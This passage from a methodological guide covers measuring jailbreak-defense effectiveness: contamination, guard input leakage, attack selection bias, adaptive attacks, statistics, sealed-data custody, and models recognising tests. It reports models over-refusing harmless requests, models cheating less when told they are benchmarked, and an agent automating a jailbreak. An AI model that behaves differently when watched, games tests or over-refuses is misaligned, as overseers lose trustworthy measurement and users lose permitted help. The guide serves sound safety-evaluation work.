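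False refusals also depend on the model. With no defense, one of the two models in *Blind, Not Weak* failed to help with 26% of the harmless requests and the other with 60%. If the example team measures false refusals on one model with its filter in place, it should report separately how many of them the filter added.

A filter may also behave differently when combined with other defenses. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six defenses directly and succeeded 57% of the time, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests of each defense. With a seventh defense added, the stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests instead of the predicted 60, including 23 that no defense had refused on its own.

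### Public prompts in training data

The second hundred requests in *Blind, Not Weak* had not influenced the researchers' decisions, but they came from HarmBench, which has been public since 2024. The guards, the protected models or the grader may therefore have been trained on them, which would be a form of data snooping.

To check, the example team can write new prompts in the same attack families and on similar subjects. Suppose 12 of 250 public attacks (4.8%) and 30 of 250 new ones (12%) get past the filter. The difference is 7.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the new prompts may be harder. The team should also run both sets of prompts through a filter that can't have learned the public ones, such as a simple set of rules written by someone who hasn't read them. If the same gap appears, difficulty is the more likely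 cause.

Newly written harmless requests need the same comparison, because a filter trained on a public set of harmless requests will block fewer of those in the test than it would block of new ones. Rewording public prompts is a poor substitute for writing new ones, because a model may still recognize the original request.

### What the defense can read during the test

Evaluation software can give a defense information that no real defender would have. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), many of whom also wrote *Blind, Not Weak*, measured how much this matters for a guard. When a protected model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the guard or from the model itself. An evaluator can easily tell which, because the guard always returns the same fixed message. The researchers kept the guard, the two models and the grader the same and changed what the guard could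 read. The counts are per 100 attacks.

| Text the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| What the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
| The original request, without disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The situation in the last row can't occur in real use, because attackers do not send the undisguised request along with the attack. But some test collections store the two side by side, and evaluation code can easily pass the wrong one to the guard. When the guard read the undisguised request, attack success fell to 1%, compared with 25 to 48% when it read what the attacker had sent. New prompts would not expose this mistake, because the code would pass the guard the undisguised version of those too.

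Under realistic conditions, the guard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points, compared with 38 to 59 points when it could read the original request. For another defense, which checks an answer and may rewrite it, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to 3, and the remaining 3 could be chance. The researchers had collected results from the two ways of testing at different times, so they reran four of the comparisons in a single campaign. The gap between the two ways of testing was then 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 before. There was almost no gap for a third defense, which takes a vote among answers to reworded requests.

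Zhang and colleagues devised the analysis of the guard's share after collecting their first data, so they registered predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions. Those predictions held, but another registered prediction failed. They had expected the answer-rewriting defense to benefit because the original request helped it recognize harmful answers, but the recognition stage made no measurable difference. In the two cases with a large effect, most of the effect came from the stage that writes the final answer. That stage was responding to the plain request instead of the attack, so the high score did not reflect better detection.

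It is unclear how many published results contain this error. The researchers examined four other evaluation programs and a benchmark, and found that the error would be easy to make, but they found no published score that it had inflated. An audit for *Blind, Not Weak* found the error in two defenses used for comparison, and fixing it changed attack success by −4 to +7 points. A team can check for the error by logging the exact text that each part of the defense receives and comparing a sample with what the attacker sent.

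### Choosing the strongest attack

Testers who try several attacks and report the most successful one tend to overstate the risk if they score it on the same trials they used to pick it. This is the same winner's curse that makes a defense chosen for its test results look safer than it is. Suppose nine attacks each have a true success rate of 30%, and the testers try each one 16 times. The best of the nine will appear to succeed 47% of the time on average.

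This error can also make a defense look better than it is. If the testers use the undefended model to pick the attack and then rerun it with a filter that does nothing, its success rate will fall from 47% to about 30%, and they would credit the filter with a 17-point reduction. Running fresh trials of the chosen attack both with and without the filter avoids this.

Choosing the attacks before the defense exists creates the opposite bias. An attacker who knows about the defense will choose whatever works best against it, so a test with older attacks understates the risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. A test can have both biases at once, and they won't necessarily cancel.

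Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, show how to avoid the first bias while measuring the second. They used nine known attacks, 100 harmful requests and three models. Their experimental defense makes a model less likely to begin an answer with words that often lead to harm, so it needs data on which openings are risky. For each attack, request and opening, the researchers generated about 100 answers and divided them at random into three parts:

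1. They used 16 answers to select the strongest attack on each request.
2. They gave 16 others to the defense, which used them to estimate the risk of each opening.
3. They used all the rest to measure how often the selected attack succeeded.

The second part has to be separate because a defense that had already learned which evaluation answers were harmful would score too well. The researchers repeated the random division 20 times and averaged the results. They selected attacks in two ways, by success without the defense and by estimated success against it.

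| Model | Attack selected without the defense: success before and after adding it | Attack selected against the defense: success before and after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 97%, then 57% | 91%, then 87% |
| Gemma 4 | 88%, then 48% | 74%, then 64% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 44%, then 4% | 22%, then 4% |

On Gemma 3, a tester who chose attacks without considering the defense would report that the defense cut attack success to 57%. An attacker who had the same nine attacks and knew about the defense would succeed 87% of the time. On Qwen 3.8, it hardly mattered whether the tester considered the defense when choosing attacks. With only four or eight answers to choose from, considering it led to slightly less successful attacks, probably because testers often pick the wrong attack from so small a sample.

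Zhou and Wang also searched for new attack prompts and scored the finished ones on newly generated answers, because they considered the search scores biased by selection. Their three-part split leaves two other problems. All the main verdicts come from one grader, Qwen 3.8, which is also one of the three protected models. All three parts also contain answers to the same 100 requests, so the results do not show which attack would be strongest on a new request. To learn that, a team would have to select its attack on one group of requests and measure it on another.

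## What a final claim can say

The example team has chosen a filter, frozen it and run it once on the sealed set, where 20 of the 500 attacks got through, an attack success rate of 4.0%. How strong a claim this result can support depends on where the attacks came from and what the developers had already seen. The table gives one claim the team could defend and one it could not for each of five kinds of evidence.

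| Evidence | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot winner, no new data | "Of 20 filters, this one let through the fewest of our 100 pilot attacks, five." | "The filter stops 95% of attacks." |
| New prompts from known attack families | "It let through 20 of 500 new prompts built by methods we knew during development." | "It stops 96% of jailbreaks." |
| Unseen attack families | "It let through 20 of 500 prompts from 25 families that nobody used in development." | "It will stop 96% of whatever attackers invent next." |
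| A new attacker who knows the defense | "Two specialists with its code and 40 hours each got past it on nine of 50 harmful requests." | "Expert attackers fail 82% of the time." |
| Monitored use | "Reviewers read a random 10,000 conversations from the first 90 days and found no harmful answers." | "No attacks succeed in real use." |

The pilot sentence is acceptable because it mentions the 20 candidates. A result on unseen attack families is stronger evidence than the same result on known ones, since defenses can do far worse on unfamiliar attacks. However, it still covers only methods that existed when the team collected the attacks.

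Monitoring provides little evidence about attack success unless attacks are common. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the reviewers' sample contains about one, and they could easily have found no harmful answers even without a filter. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe a hypothetical paper that reports 90 days of monitoring in which incidents did not worsen. They would let the paper mention this as context but not as a reason to release the model.

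To support a claim about determined attackers, a test has to use attacks like theirs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside evaluators to use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, and to report the safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the software used to run it and the effort allowed. In one case OpenAI describes, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used a coding agent to build software that reapplied the jailbreak at every step of a long task. The playbook also warns that an attack with an unrealistically large budget can make a risk look more likely or more serious than it is.

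A claim that reports an attack success rate should also state the grader and the number of attempts per prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when they graded answers by matching keywords and 2.7% when a language model graded them. In another experiment, they sent each harmful request 100 times without disguise, and the language-model grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The example team's 4.0% is for one attempt per prompt. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts on one prompt are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the team can't estimate it from single attempts.

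### The final calculation

If the 500 prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval around 4.0% runs from about 2.5% to 6.1%. If they instead come from 25 attack families of 20 prompts each, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within a family, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 500 prompts then carry about as much information as 104 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

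Dividing both counts by 4.8 gives about 4.2 breaches in 104 prompts, and applying the Clopper-Pearson method to these gives an approximate interval of 1.1% to 9.8%. The team can still claim a rate below 10%, though only just, and can no longer claim one below 7%. If its registered rule for claiming a rate below 10% had accounted for the families, it would have allowed at most about 24 breaches instead of 38.

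The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that the team should check by counting the breaches in each family. If 20 different families had one breach each, the interval for independent prompts would be about right. If all 20 breaches came from one family, the filter failed on every prompt in one of the 25 families, and the interval would run from 0.1% to 20.4%. An attacker who discovered that family would succeed nearly every time, whatever the overall rate. The team should publish the count for each family beside the overall rate.

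With no breaches, the upper bound depends heavily on the correlation the team assumes:

| Assumption | Equivalent independent prompts | 95% upper bound with no breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 500 | 0.6% |
| Correlation of 0.2 within families | 104 | 2.8% |
| Each family succeeds or fails as a whole | 25 | 11% |

Claiming a rate below 0.6% would be reckless for templated attacks. The 11% bound is probably too pessimistic for the average rate, but if the 25 families are a random sample of attackers' methods, the bound also applies to the share of methods that could still beat the filter.

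For the result with 20 breaches, the team could write: "We chose this filter from 20 candidates using separate pilot data. In one test on sealed prompts, with one attempt each, 20 of 500 attacks got through (4.0%, 95% interval about 1% to 10%, allowing for 25 attack families). The filter blocked 15 of 500 harmless requests (3.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 4.9%)." The team should also name the grader and the version of the protected model, and say whether the developers knew the attack families. The interval for harmless requests assumes that the requests are independent.

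### The exposure record

Readers can't judge from the numbers alone whether the sealed set was really sealed. Large developers rarely give them much help. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training and test data overlap. An exposure record supplies this history and can be as short as one page. The example team's might contain the following:

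| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 20 filters, then two revisions of the best one. The second revision went to the sealed test. |
| Looks at each dataset | Pilot prompts: 22 scored runs. Sealed prompts: one run, on 3 March. |
| Who saw what, and when | Four developers read every pilot failure. A colleague outside the team held the sealed prompts and gave the developers the results on 4 March. |
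| Changes after the first look | On 9 March the developers added a rule based on the sealed failures. The 4.0% does not apply to the new version. |
| Exclusions | The colleague removed 12 duplicates under a written rule before the test, and nothing afterward. |

The fourth entry is easy to leave out. A team that reads its 20 failures, fixes several and ships the improved filter will be tempted to advertise it with the 4.0% measured before the fixes, or to rerun the sealed set and advertise a lower figure.

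In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, Meiklejohn (2026) treats anything computed from test data as test data, including stored features, cutoffs and rankings of candidates. A person or AI agent who reads an evaluation report and proposes the next version also carries information from the test. Meiklejohn was building software to recognize songs in live concert recordings, and data had leaked between his training and test sets. His project deleted 1,120 derived files, some because of the leak and some because of a separate measurement fault. One integrity check had passed only because both numbers it compared came from the same contaminated calculation.

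In Meiklejohn's view, exposure applies to a particular claim, a candidate and the later versions that inherit decisions from it, so opening a dataset doesn't spoil it forever. Once the example team has seen the sealed results, those prompts can't confirm the chosen filter or any later version of it, even if the team deletes the scores or asks someone else to rerun the test. But another team that has never seen the prompts or the results could use those prompts to test an unrelated defense.

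This rule is sensible when data is scarce, and it is more accurate than labeling data clean or dirty. But it depends on tracing influence, which gets harder with time. Developers change teams, and published results shape the work of people who never open the files, as happened with the DARPA intrusion data. Later language models may also have trained on the prompts. Meiklejohn treats doubtful cases as exposed. A safety team should probably do the same, and treat any set whose prompts it has published as exposed for new defenses.

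### Who holds the sealed data

If a team holds its own sealed set, outsiders must take its word that nobody looked at it. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks and tests their safeguards, describes in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how an independent holder can work. It keeps a private set of tasks for each evaluation and compares models' results on that set with their results on the tasks it shares more widely. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them. SecureBio also adds canary strings, unusual pieces of text that make leaked copies easy to find.

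Developers receive only summary scores, and SecureBio forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavorable results. SecureBio sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the findings.

A holder can't keep prompts entirely secret if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer's logs may record every prompt. The holder then relies on a contract or runs the system somewhere the developer can't see. The holder should also limit how many versions one developer can submit.

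Publishing the prompts also has drawbacks. In late 2025, NIST described how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online during tests. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. But outsiders who can't see the prompts can't discover that half of them were harmless, that 400 were copies of one script, or that the judge missed obvious failures.

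Vishwarupe and colleagues try to reconcile secrecy with checking. They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to list each safety claim about an advanced model and state which version they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards running. The strength of a claim would then depend on who can check it:

- If the authors publish the prompts, code and grading rules, the claim gets full weight.
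- If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven experts could examine the material, and the claim would get strong but qualified support.
- If even the panel can't see the material, the authors may mention the result as context but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The proposal has practical weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. Few people are qualified to sit on such a panel, and many of them have ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the submitting authors in the past five years, which would shrink the pool further. The trial version would handle at most five papers a year. They also allow data to be withheld only because of risks such as misuse, security and privacy, not to keep a test usable. Under a strict reading, the example team would have to publish ordinary jailbreak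 prompts after a single use.

Temporary secrecy seems the best compromise for most defense teams. An outsider holds the prompts while the set is in use, and the team publishes them when it retires the set. Until then, a second outsider can check the prompts and the grading under a confidentiality agreement. That check has to be thorough. If the outsider reviews a random 50 of the 500 verdicts and finds no mistakes, as many as 27 of the 500 could still be wrong, more than the 20 breaches the team reported. Reviewing all 500 would take a few days and would show how many are wrong.

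Some companies have begun to let outsiders inspect their evaluations on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. Such access can reveal faults that published scores would not show, but the public then has to trust the inspectors and the terms they work under.

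### When the model recognizes the test

Many language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test, the attack success rate on the sealed set will be lower than it would be in ordinary use. Splitting the data differently can't correct this, because every part of the split is still a test.

The problem mainly affects refusals by the protected model and defenses trained into it, since a simple filter does not reason about why it received a request. Suppose the example team's filter blocks 400 of the 500 sealed attacks, and the model refuses 80 of the remaining 100. If it would refuse only 60 of those 100 in real use, the attack success rate would be 8% instead of 4%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this difference between testing and real use.

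*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Models may notice less when nobody asks them, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what they recognize unprompted. Jailbreak tests may be especially easy to spot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared safety evaluations with real use by how often the model's responses mentioned being tested, and found similar rates except on the jailbreak evaluation.

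Whether recognition changes behavior is less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

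Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an effect in the other direction. Researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models often reasoned that they were being tested, but their behavior depended on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, apparently because they took the warning for an attack. The test and the real cases matched only approximately.

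Experiments that suppress awareness of being tested inside a model are hard to interpret. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, fixed the activity of 5,000 neurons linked to remarks about being tested. One open model, QwQ-32B, then almost stopped making such remarks and also refused fewer harmful requests. The missing remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half of it came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. So a drop in refusals after such an intervention doesn't prove that the model had been refusing because it suspected a test.

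A team can at least measure how often the protected model mentions being tested, both on the sealed prompts and in real use, and report both rates. A low rate is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A better check is to build the test from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted misbehavior with graders fixed in advance. The model mentioned being tested about as rarely as in real use. After release, they compared their forecasts with what happened. Most were within a factor of two to five, but one kind of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted.

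This method suits misbehavior in ordinary conversations better than it suits attacks. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. If one in 10,000 were an attack, there would be only about 130 attacks, roughly a quarter the size of the example team's sealed set.
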